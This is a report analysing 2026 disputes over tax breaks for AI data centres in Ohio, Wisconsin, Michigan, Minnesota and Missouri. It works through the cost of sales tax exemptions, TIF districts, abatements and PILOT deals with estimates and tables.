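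The legislature still hadn't settled the question when it returned after the election. A bill from Senators Bill Blessing, a Republican, and Kent Smith, a Democrat, had its first hearing in November, eight months after its introduction. It would end new exemptions from October 1, 2027, according to Payne (2026), in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*. If Acton lifted the pause in January, companies would have almost nine months to sign agreements before the deadline. Blessing expected reform "over time" but called the alliance of businesses and unions against it "very formidable".

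### The case for keeping the exemption

That alliance, which includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the construction unions, wrote to Huffman in March 2026 to oppose an override. Donaldson (2026), in *Big tech, unions ask Ohio leader to leave data center tax break*, quotes their warning that ending new agreements could make it harder to "finance, construct and secure tenants for" data centres. The warning is most plausible for colocation companies, whose potential tenants could rent space in a state that doesn't tax their servers.

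After DeWine announced the pause, the Chamber said every neighbouring state offered incentives as good as Ohio's or better, according to The Vindicator's *Pause on data center tax breaks brings mixed views*. Dorsey Hager, who leads a group of construction unions in central Ohio, worried that developers still finalising plans or permits would reconsider.

The Chamber's research foundation estimated that data centres generated more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, of which only $260 million came directly from the industry. The rest came from other activity that the foundation attributed to data centres. It also predicted that ending the exemption would reduce data-centre investment by about 35 percent over five years.

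Suppose Ohio had taxed all purchases in 2024 and lost 35 percent of the industry as a result. State and local governments would have collected 65 percent of the $722 million they waived, or about $469 million. They would have lost 35 percent of roughly $1 billion, or $350 million. By the Chamber's own estimates, they would have had a net gain of about $119 million.

The calculation is rough because it treats a fall in future investment as if it had reduced all of the industry's tax revenue at once, and it leaves out what the lost construction jobs were worth to workers. It also assumes that the state could tax companies with existing agreements. Still, the Chamber's consultants themselves recommended capping the incentives and improving the reporting of their cost. These changes would have addressed the budget problem without ending the exemption.

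### Local tax breaks continue

DeWine's pause applies only to sales tax. On July 9, 2026, six weeks after the pause began, the city council in Trenton, north of Cincinnati, gave the developer Prologis a property tax abatement for a planned data centre. Prologis will save 75 percent of the tax on the buildings' value for 15 years, according to Nissley (2026), in *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center*.

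Such terms are common in Ohio. All 17 data centres in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, received abatements of 65 to 100 percent for 15 years. Cologix obtained local abatements for both projects in its June application, including one that waives the whole tax for 15 years. The failed bill's 50 percent limit would have ruled out terms like those in Trenton and New Albany for future projects.

Ohio's local governments also collect less from a data centre than Loudoun County does because the state has abolished local property tax on general business equipment. A company with a full sales tax exemption therefore pays neither sales tax nor property tax on its servers. Policy Matters Ohio has proposed taxing data centres' equipment as another way to limit their tax savings (Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*). The tax could apply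 to companies whose sales tax agreements the state cannot easily cancel, although they would probably challenge a tax that applied only to data centres.

### What other states changed in 2026

Ohio's governor ordered the pause, so it isn't among the laws eight states passed in 2026 to restrict data-centre tax breaks. Maine was the only state to repeal all of its available breaks, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Legislation failed in 17 other states.

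| State | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature | Repealed all tax breaks for data centres |
| Washington | Legislature | Ended the exemption for replacement servers and refurbished data centres |
| Alabama | Legislature | Shortened the time companies can use tax breaks |
| Oregon | Legislature | Paused tax breaks pending a study |
| Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio | Governor | Paused incentives for data centres |
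| Nebraska | Governor | Excluded data centres from the main business incentive programme |

Arizona also paused its exemption for newcomers, while Virginia kept its exemption and added a temporary electricity tax.

DeWine cited the exemption's growing use and the legislature's study as his reasons for the pause. In Illinois, JB Pritzker paused incentives after legislators failed to meet his request to raise data centres' electricity rates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). A governor can impose a pause quickly and use it as leverage over legislators or companies, but a successor can lift it just as easily.

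Washington's law is unusual because it affects existing data centres. From July 1, 2026, replacement servers no longer qualify for the exemption, according to *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, a guide by the law firm Venable. New data centres can still buy their first servers tax-free. This is a sensible way to cut the cost if the aim is to attract new data centres, since companies will probably keep replacing servers in existing ones even without the exemption.

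### Why existing agreements survive

Most of the other changes do not affect projects that states have already approved. Maine's repeal does not apply to data centres that were already operating, and Ohio's pause keeps all existing exemptions in place, as News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers* reported.

The main obstacle to ending Ohio's existing exemptions is that they are contracts. The US and Ohio constitutions both restrict laws that impair contracts. Courts sometimes let a state change its own contracts for an important public purpose, but they defer less when the state would benefit financially. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, who had long argued that the official forecasts were too low, questioned whether Ohio could legally get out of its long-term agreements.

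The exemption law does little to limit the cost. The Tax Credit Authority can reduce an exemption if a company breaks its terms, and it can reclaim past tax if a company closes a data centre and does not reopen it within 18 months. These powers protect the state when a company invests too little, but the cost rose because companies invested more than Ohio expected, which does not break the terms.

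Breaking the agreements could also damage Ohio's reputation, a concern that business groups raised in Virginia. Smith nevertheless wants to claw back taxes the state has already waived. He has also claimed that an earlier repeal would have saved Ohio $1.5 billion, but his proposal covered only new agreements, so the state still would not have collected most of that money.

Under existing agreements, Amazon, Meta and Google, three of the largest builders, can also claim the exemption for any data centre they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to contract documents obtained by the Statehouse News Bureau. The pause therefore mainly affects newcomers and smaller companies. Even if the state's losses stayed at their 2025 level, Ohio would give up another $2.3 billion, as much as the whole official tally, about every 18 months.

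## How voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, took control of tax incentives

In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee, voted by two to one to require a referendum before the city creates another large tax-increment financing (TIF) district. The city council had unanimously approved one for a $15 billion AI campus.

Vantage Data Centers, a Denver-based developer, is building the campus with OpenAI and Oracle, which will use it. The first phase has four data-centre buildings on 672 acres and should draw about 1.3 gigawatts. The City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025) gives a completion date of 2028 and predicts more than 1,000 long-term jobs. Vantage may build a second phase on land to the north.

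### How the TIF district works

The land was worth about $9.6 million before the project. The city expected the high prices Vantage paid for it to raise the district's starting value to about $120 million. Local governments continue to receive the tax on that $120 million. In the City of Port Washington's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Project Plan* (2025), officials forecast that new buildings will add $2.114 billion of taxable value by 2032. At the local tax rate of $14.51 per $1,000, the extra tax comes to:

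$2.114 billion × 0.01451 ≈ $30.7 million a year

The new taxable value is far below the $15 billion cost of the campus, mainly because Wisconsin does not levy property tax on servers.

Vantage advances the money to build the infrastructure in Port Washington's TIF district, and the city repays it, with 7 percent interest, from the extra tax the district generates. Cities usually borrow to build such infrastructure.

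| Cost to the district | Amount |
|---|---|
| Water, sewer and related works | $175.5 million |
| Electrical substation | $91.0 million |
| Interest | $187.5 million |
| Fees, administration and payments to the neighbouring town | $4.6 million |
| Total | $458.6 million |

News reports often say the district is paying for $175 million of infrastructure, but that figure leaves out the substation. The city has told residents that Vantage will pay for all the power infrastructure the campus needs. That may protect other electricity customers, but Vantage recovers the substation's cost through its property tax.

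Interest makes up such a large share because repayment is slow. At the start of 2035, the city expects to owe Vantage $218.5 million. It expects to pay $30.5 million that year, of which half, $15.3 million, will cover interest, leaving a debt of $203.3 million.

The city expects to finish repaying Vantage in 2045. The extra tax would then go to local governments from 2046, in these yearly amounts at current rates:

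| Recipient | Extra tax |
|---|---|
| School district | $14.8 million |
| City | $11.5 million |
| Ozaukee County | $2.6 million |
| Technical college | $1.7 million |

Like Indiana, Wisconsin limits how much property tax local governments can raise, so part of this money would probably lower other property owners' tax bills instead of paying for new services.

Residents do get a small benefit earlier. Ziehm reported in *$175M TIF district to help finance data center* that Vantage agreed to delay the district so that the higher land value would count towards its starting value. Mayor Ted Neitzke said this would bring the city about $650,000 in 2027 and save the owner of a $350,000 house $170. He also estimated that homeowners' share of the city's tax burden would fall from 80 percent to 25 percent by 2035. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the city's plan, under which Vantage will still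 be getting its extra tax back in 2035, unless he counted that money as part of Vantage's contribution.

### Who carries the risk

Vantage carries most of the financial risk. Under a draft of the City of Port Washington's *Development Agreement* (2025), repayments come only from the extra tax and stop when the district closes. The city's lawyer, Chris Smith, told Ziehm that if the tax doesn't cover Vantage's costs, "then they won't get reimbursed."

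If the buildings were worth 20 percent less than expected and the infrastructure cost the same, then on the plan's other assumptions the city would still owe Vantage about $116 million when the district reached its 20-year limit in 2047. Vantage would lose that money, but it would already have received about $430 million on an outlay of $268 million, enough to recover its costs and earn interest at a lower rate than planned. Local governments would wait two more years for the extra tax.

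The city expects to owe Vantage $148 million by the end of 2027, which would add more than $10 million a year in interest. If the buildings opened a year late, that interest would accumulate without any extra tax revenue to pay it.

Vantage has no obligation to build the second phase, which accounts for 46 percent of the expected new value. Most of the planned water and sewer works are also for that phase, which reduces the risk. If Vantage built only the first phase, the extra tax from it would repay its costs by about 2044.

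Another risk is that other property owners will have to pay more tax. Ozaukee Press' *It’s time for a TIF moratorium*, an editorial in the local newspaper, points out that new buildings in a TIF district raise the city's limit on property tax even though the tax on them goes to repay the developer. Suppose a city has $2 billion of taxable property and raises $10 million a year. A data centre then adds $200 million of value inside a TIF district, which lets the city raise 10 percent more, or $11 million. If the city does, property owners outside the district together pay the extra $1 million.

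Michael Gasper, an alderman who voted for the district, replied that the city could choose not to use the higher limit. He hoped legislators would let cities defer the increase until a district closes. That would be sensible, because a city with a tight budget will be tempted to use the increase straight away.

### Whether the district is a subsidy

The city argues that residents aren't subsidising Vantage. "There is no money from taxpayers other than Vantage involved," it said in a statement quoted in *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026). Neitzke said paying for the infrastructure directly would have raised tax bills by $72 in the first year, another $614 in the second and another $104 in the third. He and Smith thought Vantage would not pay for it without reimbursement, because other places were offering incentives.

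Opponents reply that other property owners don't get their taxes back to cover the cost of developing their land. Great Lakes Neighbors, Inc.'s *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the district, argues that the city could have charged Vantage for the works through a special assessment. The group also took Vantage's ability to advance the full cost as evidence that it didn't need help. The Ozaukee Press adds that Vantage was already buying land at "exorbitant prices" and was well on the way to securing its tenants.

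As critics say, this is a subsidy. Vantage's tax would normally help pay for schools and other services, but for about 18 years nearly all the tax on its new buildings will pay for infrastructure Vantage needs. The $458 million opponents often cite overstates the subsidy's value because it includes interest paid over many years. If Vantage's cost of capital is 7 percent, the repayments are worth only the $268 million it spends. The interest also compensates Vantage for taking a risk the city would otherwise have carried.

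It is less clear whether the subsidy was necessary. Wisconsin law requires a finding that the development would not happen without TIF. The city cited Vantage's interest in other sites and argued that the state's sales tax exemption was further evidence that the project needed public support. But the exemption doesn't prove that Vantage also needed TIF. If the company would have come anyway, the local governments are giving up about $30 million a year in tax for most of the district's life, but if it would have gone elsewhere, they would never have collected that tax.

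The city's plan also contradicts itself. One passage says that better water and sewer systems "will benefit all utility customers", while another says that no improvement in the district will benefit property outside it. The second claim matters legally because a TIF district can't pay for the share of a project that benefits property outside its boundaries.

### How residents forced a referendum

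Residents can propose a local ordinance by petition under a Wisconsin procedure called direct legislation. Great Lakes Neighbors United, a group opposed to the campus, submitted a petition with more than 1,000 signatures in late November 2025, shortly after the city approved the district.

The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2026 to keep the proposal off the ballot. The city was the defendant but told the court that it also had concerns about whether the ordinance was legal. In February Judge Adam Gerol refused to block the vote.

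The measure passed on April 7 with 66.4 percent of the vote, about 2,710 to 1,371, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). Turnout was nearly 51 percent. Supporters hoped the measure would become a model for other towns, according to Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (2026).

The ordinance requires voters to approve any new TIF district with project costs or a starting value above $10 million. It applies to TIF districts for housing and other businesses as well as data centres, but it doesn't cover other kinds of tax break. The Federation of American Scientists inaccurately describes it as requiring a vote before the city offers any tax incentive to a data-centre developer. The ordinance doesn't ban data centres, so a developer that pays for its own infrastructure doesn't need voters' approval under it.

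The vote doesn't affect the $458 million district the city had already approved, as Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) explains. Vantage's second phase probably won't need a referendum, because its land is in the same district.

### The court cases

Gerol dismissed Great Lakes Neighbors' lawsuit against the existing district in September 2026. The group may still complain to the state's revenue department or seek an audit.

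*Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* (Schulz, 2026) reports that in October Gerol also dismissed the business groups' challenge to the ordinance. The association warned that investment would "go elsewhere" and said higher courts should examine the ruling. It has a reasonable point about delay, since a developer now has to wait for a referendum after the usual hearings and reviews. But the city can still offer large incentives if it persuades voters they are worthwhile.

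In a separate case, a judge ruled in November that the city had broken Wisconsin's open-records law in handling a request for documents about the campus (Calvi, 2026, *Port Washington data center*). The neighbour who had sued over delays and omissions won damages (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

### Wisconsin's sales tax exemption

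Port Washington's voters have no say over the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is probably a larger tax break for the campus. Wisconsin created the exemption in its 2023–25 budget. It waives the 5 percent state tax and local sales taxes on servers, cooling systems, construction materials and electricity. To qualify, a company must invest a minimum amount within five years, ranging from $50 million to $150 million depending on the county's population.

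In 2023 the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau, which advises legislators on budgets, had no overall estimate of what the tax break would cost. It gave only the example of a $215.5 million data centre, which would save $8.5 million in tax during construction and $735,000 a year afterwards. In 2026 the bureau estimated the cost of the tax break for four certified projects: Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, Vantage's in Port Washington, Meta's in Beaver Dam and a much smaller one for the software company Epic in Verona. Wisconsin Watch reported that the state would forgo $1.5 billion during construction and $369 million a year once the projects were complete.

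The bureau based its estimate on a total investment of $36.9 billion, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Data center tax exemption could give away billions* (2026). At a 5 percent tax rate, $369 million a year in tax implies $7.4 billion of annual purchases, a fifth of that investment. The bureau may therefore have assumed that companies replace everything every five years. The real cost could be higher or lower, because AI operators often replace servers sooner but buildings last much longer.

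Port Washington accounts for about 41 percent of the planned investment. If the tax savings are proportional, its campus would save about $600 million during construction and $150 million a year afterwards. The TIF district returns at most about $31 million a year.

Most of the exemption's cost is still to come, since companies saved only $10.8 million in 2024 and at least $12.2 million in 2025. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Watch that the state could not realistically have collected the forecast revenue because the data centres probably would not have come without incentives. Jason Stein, president of the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a think tank, thought the state could recover much of it through other taxes.

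Milton's argument is more convincing for the $1.5 billion than for the $369 million a year, because much of the annual sum would come from replacement servers for data centres that companies had already built.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Seven months after Port Washington's referendum, voters in other towns voted on data centres, but mostly on whether companies could build them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3, all of which CNBC described as restrictions on construction. Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

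These examples from 2026 show the difference:

| Place | Month | What the measure does | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | Requires a vote on large new TIF districts | Incentives |
| Monterey Park, California | June | Bans data centres | Construction |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | November | Ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | Construction |
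| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | November | Ban data centres | Construction |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | November | Requires a vote on projects above $450 million at a former General Motors site | Construction |

Janesville's measure most closely resembles Port Washington's because it gives voters the final decision on individual projects. Ballotpedia reports that the city council had been considering an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data centre for the site. Under the Janesville measure, voters could reject a project even if its developer wanted no tax break.

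Voters sided against data centres in every contest but one, so Janesville's measure presumably passed. The results reflected anger over utility costs and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Repealing a tax break would do little about either. A ban addresses them more directly, but the town gives up the property tax that a data centre would pay. Port Washington's approach keeps that revenue available, as do decisions by elected boards to cut abatements.

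Tax breaks featured in some candidates' campaigns. In Texas, James Talarico won a US Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). As a US senator, Talarico won't vote on the exemption, because only the Texas Legislature can repeal it. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

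## How a Michigan township cut a tax break and Google gave one up in Minnesota

Port Washington's voters took control of their city's future tax breaks. In July 2026 the board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, cut a tax abatement it had already promised for a $43 billion AI campus to about a ninth of what Oracle had requested. Three days later, it restored the full amount on its lawyers' advice. In October, Google gave up a tax break of up to $80 million in Hermantown, Minnesota, and the city council approved its data centre about two weeks later.

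### How a zoning dispute committed Saline Township

The Saline campus, known as The Barn, will occupy a 575-acre site and draw 1.4 gigawatts, according to *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025). The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone are building it for Oracle, whose customer there is OpenAI.

The township first tried to keep the campus out, and in September 2025 its board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land from agricultural to industrial use, as Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center*. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, had warned that the township might be sued because it had no land zoned for industry, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township reviews data center rezoning at special meeting*. Michigan bans exclusionary zoning, so a local government can't completely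 shut out a lawful land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it and suitable land exists. Related Digital sued the township, alleging that it had violated this ban.

According to Planet Detroit (2025), township treasurer Jennifer Zink had argued that demand for data centres was regional and not specific to the township. This was a weak defence, because Michigan's zoning statute also counts need in the surrounding area.

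The board voted 4 to 1 to settle and won better terms. Related Digital had offered $2 million for farmland preservation and $5 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The final agreement raised those amounts to $4 million and $8 million and added $2 million for a community fund. The developer also agreed to pay for road improvements and build its own sewer system. In return, the township had to allow the campus and support a 12-year, 50 percent property tax abatement. Part of the farmland money was due only after the township approved the abatement, according to Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*.

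On October 15, 2025, a judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which has the force of a court order. The board later cancelled the industrial zoning, so only the judgment now allows the campus to be built. The cancellation also prevented a referendum on the rezoning, according to Sheldon. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, tried to intervene in the case, but the judge ruled that her request came months too late.

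### A tax law written for factories

Oracle's abatement comes under Michigan's Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts Act of 1974. A local government first creates an industrial development district. A company in the district can then apply for an exemption certificate, which both the local government and the State Tax Commission must approve, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *13400 Mount Elliott v. State Tax Com'n* (2022).

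Gardner (2026) writes in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that legislators designed these abatements for manufacturers that create many jobs. The Barn's developers promise 450 jobs on site, about one for every $96 million of investment. The abatement covers equipment as well as buildings, so it grows with the cost of the servers.

Michigan also exempts large data centres from sales and use tax. A company that claims this exemption can't also receive a local property tax break unless the local government agrees by resolution, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption* page. State law therefore let Saline Township decide whether to add a local tax break to the state exemption. The township gave up that choice in the settlement, when the campus's declared value was much lower.

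### What the abatement is worth

The settlement put the project's value at $4.8 billion. By July 2026 Oracle was asking for an abatement on $43 billion. The settlement tied the developer to a site plan from August 2025 and barred it from enlarging the campus, so new buildings can't explain the increase. The later figure most likely includes servers that the earlier one left out.

Township documents obtained by Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, show that Oracle asked for a tax break averaging $147 million a year. Some news reports have given that figure as the total. Without a break, the campus would owe about $294 million a year in property tax, and Oracle wanted to halve that for 12 years.

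The township's alternative was to halve the tax only on the first $4.8 billion of value. It did not publish an estimate of the difference, but if tax is proportional to value, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Abatement on $43 billion | Abatement on $4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly saving for Oracle | $147 million | About $16 million |
| Average yearly tax still due | $147 million | About $278 million |
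| Saving over 12 years | $1.76 billion | About $197 million |

Oracle said the project would generate an average of more than $150 million a year in taxes for "the better part of two decades", according to WXYZ's *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*. That average is consistent with the full abatement, because the tax would rise once the 12 years ended.

Property tax is also most of what the area stands to gain from a data centre. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan calls the economic benefits of data centres modest but says host communities may gain substantially from property tax and negotiated payments.

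### The three-day cut

On July 8, the board postponed its vote after residents packed the meeting to object. On July 14, it unanimously approved the abatement with the $4.8 billion limit. It also added a clawback that applies if Oracle doesn't finish the campus or operate it for all 12 years.

Brenda Stumbo, the supervisor of nearby Ypsilanti Township, argued for the limit by pointing out that the tax application attached to the settlement "had $4 billion, not $43 billion" (WXYZ, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Related Digital's parent company called the board's decision inconsistent with the settlement and said it was examining whether the vote was valid.

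On July 17 the board voted 5 to 0 to remove the limit, but it kept the clawback. David Landry, its outside lawyer, had advised that the settlement required the larger abatement, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). The township risked having to pay damages and legal costs if it kept the limit, Planet Detroit (2026) reported.

Stumbo's argument was reasonable, but no court tested it. The township had agreed to support an application that stated a particular value, and probably no one on the board had a $1.76 billion tax break in mind. But a judge could have read the settlement as a promise to halve the tax on the agreed campus, whatever it turned out to cost.

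The township also had little reason to risk a fight. If it had won, $105 million of the extra $147 million a year would have gone to state and local education and $27 million to Washtenaw County, leaving about $15 million for the township and all other recipients. If it had lost, its own residents would have paid the damages.

By July 2026, the township could lawfully refuse very little. The 1974 act allowed it to reject the certificate, but it had promised not to. It could still add safeguards such as the clawback and restrict other projects. In June it imposed a one-year moratorium on industrial development while it rewrote its zoning rules, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026).

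### The objection to Oracle's certificate

The consent judgment binds the township, but the State Tax Commission makes its own decision on each certificate. In August, Haushalter and attorney Ellis Boal asked the commission to deny Oracle's certificate. They argued that the township had never held the public hearing that the law requires before a township creates a district, according to Milwaukee Black Media's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026), a reprint of a Michigan Advance report.

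The township had announced a hearing for September 10, 2025. After the board refused the rezoning that night, Lucas told members they no longer needed to hold the hearing. The board created the district on October 15, the day the judge entered the settlement. Boal says a new hearing can't fix the problem now, because a company may not start construction more than six months before it applies. Oracle's application gives a start date of February 6, 2026.

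The missed hearing threatens the tax break more than the board's limit did, because Oracle would lose the whole abatement if the commission refused the certificate. The township would not have broken its promise to support the abatement. The commission has refused certificates before, and a state court upheld one refusal in a case that later reached the Michigan Court of Appeals, *Delta Business Center LLC v. Delta Charter Township* (2019).

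### What Google asked for in Hermantown

Officials in Hermantown, a small city next to Duluth in north-eastern Minnesota, discussed a data centre for well over a year before residents learned the details in autumn 2025. The city then described a $650 million project that would bring at least 40 permanent jobs and up to $1 million a year in tax, according to MPR News' *After contentious zoning approval, Hermantown now delays controversial data center's permits* (2025). The city said only that a "Fortune 50 company" was behind the plan. In October 2025 the council voted 4–0 to rezone more than 200 acres, and Google's name became public the following March.

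By May 2026 the plan had grown to nearly $2 billion, in up to three phases of at least $650 million each. The City of Hermantown's *Hermantown Data Center Tax Abatement* (2026) sets out the terms. Google would first pay its property tax in full. The city would keep the first $100,000 of its own share, then return whichever of these was smaller:

- 85 percent of the new city tax from the campus
- 70 percent of the total that state law allows the city to abate

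Minnesota limits a city's abatements in any year to 10 percent of its tax base or $200,000, whichever is greater, and limits each agreement to 20 years. The Hermantown agreement also had an overall limit of $80 million.

News reports usually gave the $80 million as the value of the tax break, but Google might never have received that much. The city had first estimated that each $650 million phase would produce $1 million a year. At that rate, three phases would produce $3 million a year, and returning 85 percent of that for 20 years would cost the city $51 million.

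In return, Google offered to spend $130 million on infrastructure and give schools $40 million over 28 years, according to the city's *Development Agreement & Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026). Google would also pay the city $4.5 million over 20 years, or $225,000 a year, while the city would return up to $4 million a year on average. On cash alone, this was a poor exchange for the city's budget, although the schools did much better.

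### The delays and the approval

On May 4, after hours of public testimony, the council postponed its vote on the tax and development agreements, according to MPR News' *Hermantown tables vote on key agreements for contentious Google data center* (2026). It later postponed the vote again. Meanwhile, the city and Google had agreed to a new environmental study covering a smaller area than the study the city adopted in 2025.

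In October, Google dropped its request for the abatement. The city said in an October 14 statement that it was "pleased Google has heard" the community (Wicklund, 2026, *City Responds to Google Announcement Regarding Tax Abatement Agreement*). The council approved the project unanimously on October 30.

Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote* describes the final project as scaled down. It has three buildings instead of four, but they total about 1.66 million square feet. The earlier plan had four buildings of up to 300,000 square feet each, or at most 1.2 million in all. The approved campus therefore has more floor space than the first plan, unless the earlier figures counted only the buildings' footprints.

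Opponents objected to more than the tax break. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy had criticised a "wall of secrecy" around the project. A lawsuit filed in 2025 alleges that the city's original environmental review didn't describe the proposal as a data centre and left out details of its water and energy use, noise and light, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Hermantown kept public in dark over data center proposal* (2025). When the council approved the project, Google still faced lawsuits and a separate inquiry into its electricity supply.

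### Bargaining power after a company has chosen its site

Both tax breaks were worth about 4 percent of the planned investment. Oracle's was $1.76 billion on $43 billion, and Google's was $80 million on nearly $2 billion. But Google still needed the council's approval, while Oracle already had a court order.

Without the settlement, Oracle would have been in a weak position, and the township could probably have refused the abatement and still collected the full tax. State regulators had approved the campus's power contracts in December 2025. By April 2026 its builders had secured financing and begun major construction, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). They couldn't move any of this to another town. The companies were very unlikely to abandon the site over 4 percent of its cost, although Jordan Kleinsmith, a resident, hoped they would "pull out" if they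 didn't get the abatement.

A local government therefore has the most leverage after a company has committed to a site but before it has its final approval. Hermantown's council was in that position in 2026. St. Joseph County had been in a similar position when Amazon started building before the county council voted on its abatement. Developers can protect themselves by securing a promise of tax relief early, as Related Digital did in its settlement.

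For the same reason, these cases are poor evidence about where companies will build next. Suppose a company has spent $300 million on land, design and a grid connection when the city withdraws an $80 million tax break. Another city offers the same break, but the company would have to spend the $300 million again, so it stays. If it had spent nothing yet and the sites were otherwise equal, it would have chosen the other city.

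Hermantown is slightly better evidence than Saline because Google still needed council approval and could have left at a lower cost. But Google had already spent many months on the site and may have expected an abatement when it chose Hermantown. Google could also respond to the higher tax by building only the first phase there and putting the rest elsewhere.

Google still accepts local tax breaks. In May 2026 it obtained a 12-year abatement for a $7.8 billion project in Van Buren Township, Michigan, in the county next to Saline's, according to the Belleville Area Independent. Its decision in Hermantown applied to one site, unlike the company-wide promises on local taxes that some technology companies have made. Companies looking for a site can also still find local governments that offer tax breaks. In the week Google dropped its request, Lowndes County, Alabama, voted 3 to 2 to approve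 a 20-year abatement for a data centre backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Lowndes County Commission approves 20-year tax abatement for Nvidia-backed data center* (Everett, 2026).

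## Agreements in Missouri and Maryland that make builders pay for roads and water

A developer that agrees to pay for roads, water and sewers usually wants something in return. In Festus, Missouri, about 35 miles south of St. Louis, the developer wanted relief from most of the property tax on equipment for 25 years, and the city council approved a deal in March 2026. The developer in Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a promise that zoning rules would not change. The county announced a $110 million package in September and rejected it within two weeks.

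### What Festus agreed to

CRG, the development arm of the construction company Clayco, plans to build a data centre on 361 acres in Festus and let another company operate it. The council approved the agreement 6 to 2 after 27 residents spoke against the project and none spoke for it, according to Leader Publications' *Council OKs data center agreement*. CRG intends to spend at least $6 billion on construction and equipment in the first phase.

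CRG must pay for the roads, water mains and sewers that the project needs, on and off the site. It will give the city up to $5 million for a fire station, and it must sign a contract with the local electric utility that makes CRG responsible for its own power infrastructure. It pays full property tax on land and buildings. The waiver covers only equipment, and CRG makes a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) for the part that the waiver doesn't cover.

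| Years | Equipment tax waived | CRG's community payments to the city |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 percent | $3 million a year |
| 6–10 | 95 percent | $5 million a year |
| 11–15 | 95 percent | None |
| 16–25 | 75 percent | None |

Leader Publications reports that the community payments last only as long as CRG receives the waiver, which has to come from the Jefferson County Port Authority. The Federation of American Scientists says the same condition applies to the fire station money.

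Brian Malone, the city attorney, told the council that the project would bring in $1.3 billion over 25 years. Property tax and PILOTs make up $800 million of that, including $89 million for the city. The community payments and fire station add $45 million. The remaining $455 million, roughly, must be the city's utility tax. CRG would owe the utility tax and the tax on its buildings even without an agreement, so the city didn't gain most of the $1.3 billion by negotiating.

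The total averages $52 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the $80 million a year that Malone gave in KRPS's *Festus council approves $6 billion data center plan despite massive public pushback* (2026), unless he meant a peak year.

### What the equipment waiver is worth

The city's $800 million forecast already reflects local tax rates, so it can serve as the basis for a rough estimate of the waived tax. The estimate needs three assumptions:

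- The $6 billion consists of $4.3 billion of equipment and $1.7 billion of buildings.
- The operator replaces equipment every five years at the same price, and its taxable value averages 40 percent of its cost.
- Buildings keep their full value, and the tax rate is the same for both.

Equipment and buildings would then each have a taxable value of about $1.7 billion and owe the same yearly tax, x. Over 25 years the buildings pay 25x. The equipment pays nothing for five years, 5 percent for ten and 25 percent for ten, which adds up to 3x:

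25x + 3x = $800 million, so x ≈ $28.6 million a year

Tax waived = 25x − 3x = 22x ≈ $629 million

This implies a tax rate of about 1.7 percent of value, a little above Port Washington's 1.45 percent. The $45 million in payments would replace 7 percent of the waived tax. The answer changes a great deal with the balance between equipment and buildings:

| Full equipment tax compared with building tax | Waived over 25 years | Payments as a share of waived tax |
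|---|---|---|
| Half | $332 million | 14 percent |
| Equal | $629 million | 7 percent |
| Double | $1,135 million | 4 percent |

The waiver could also become more valuable, as Oracle's tax break did in Saline Township. The operator in Festus will save more tax if it buys more equipment than CRG expects, but the community payments will stay the same.

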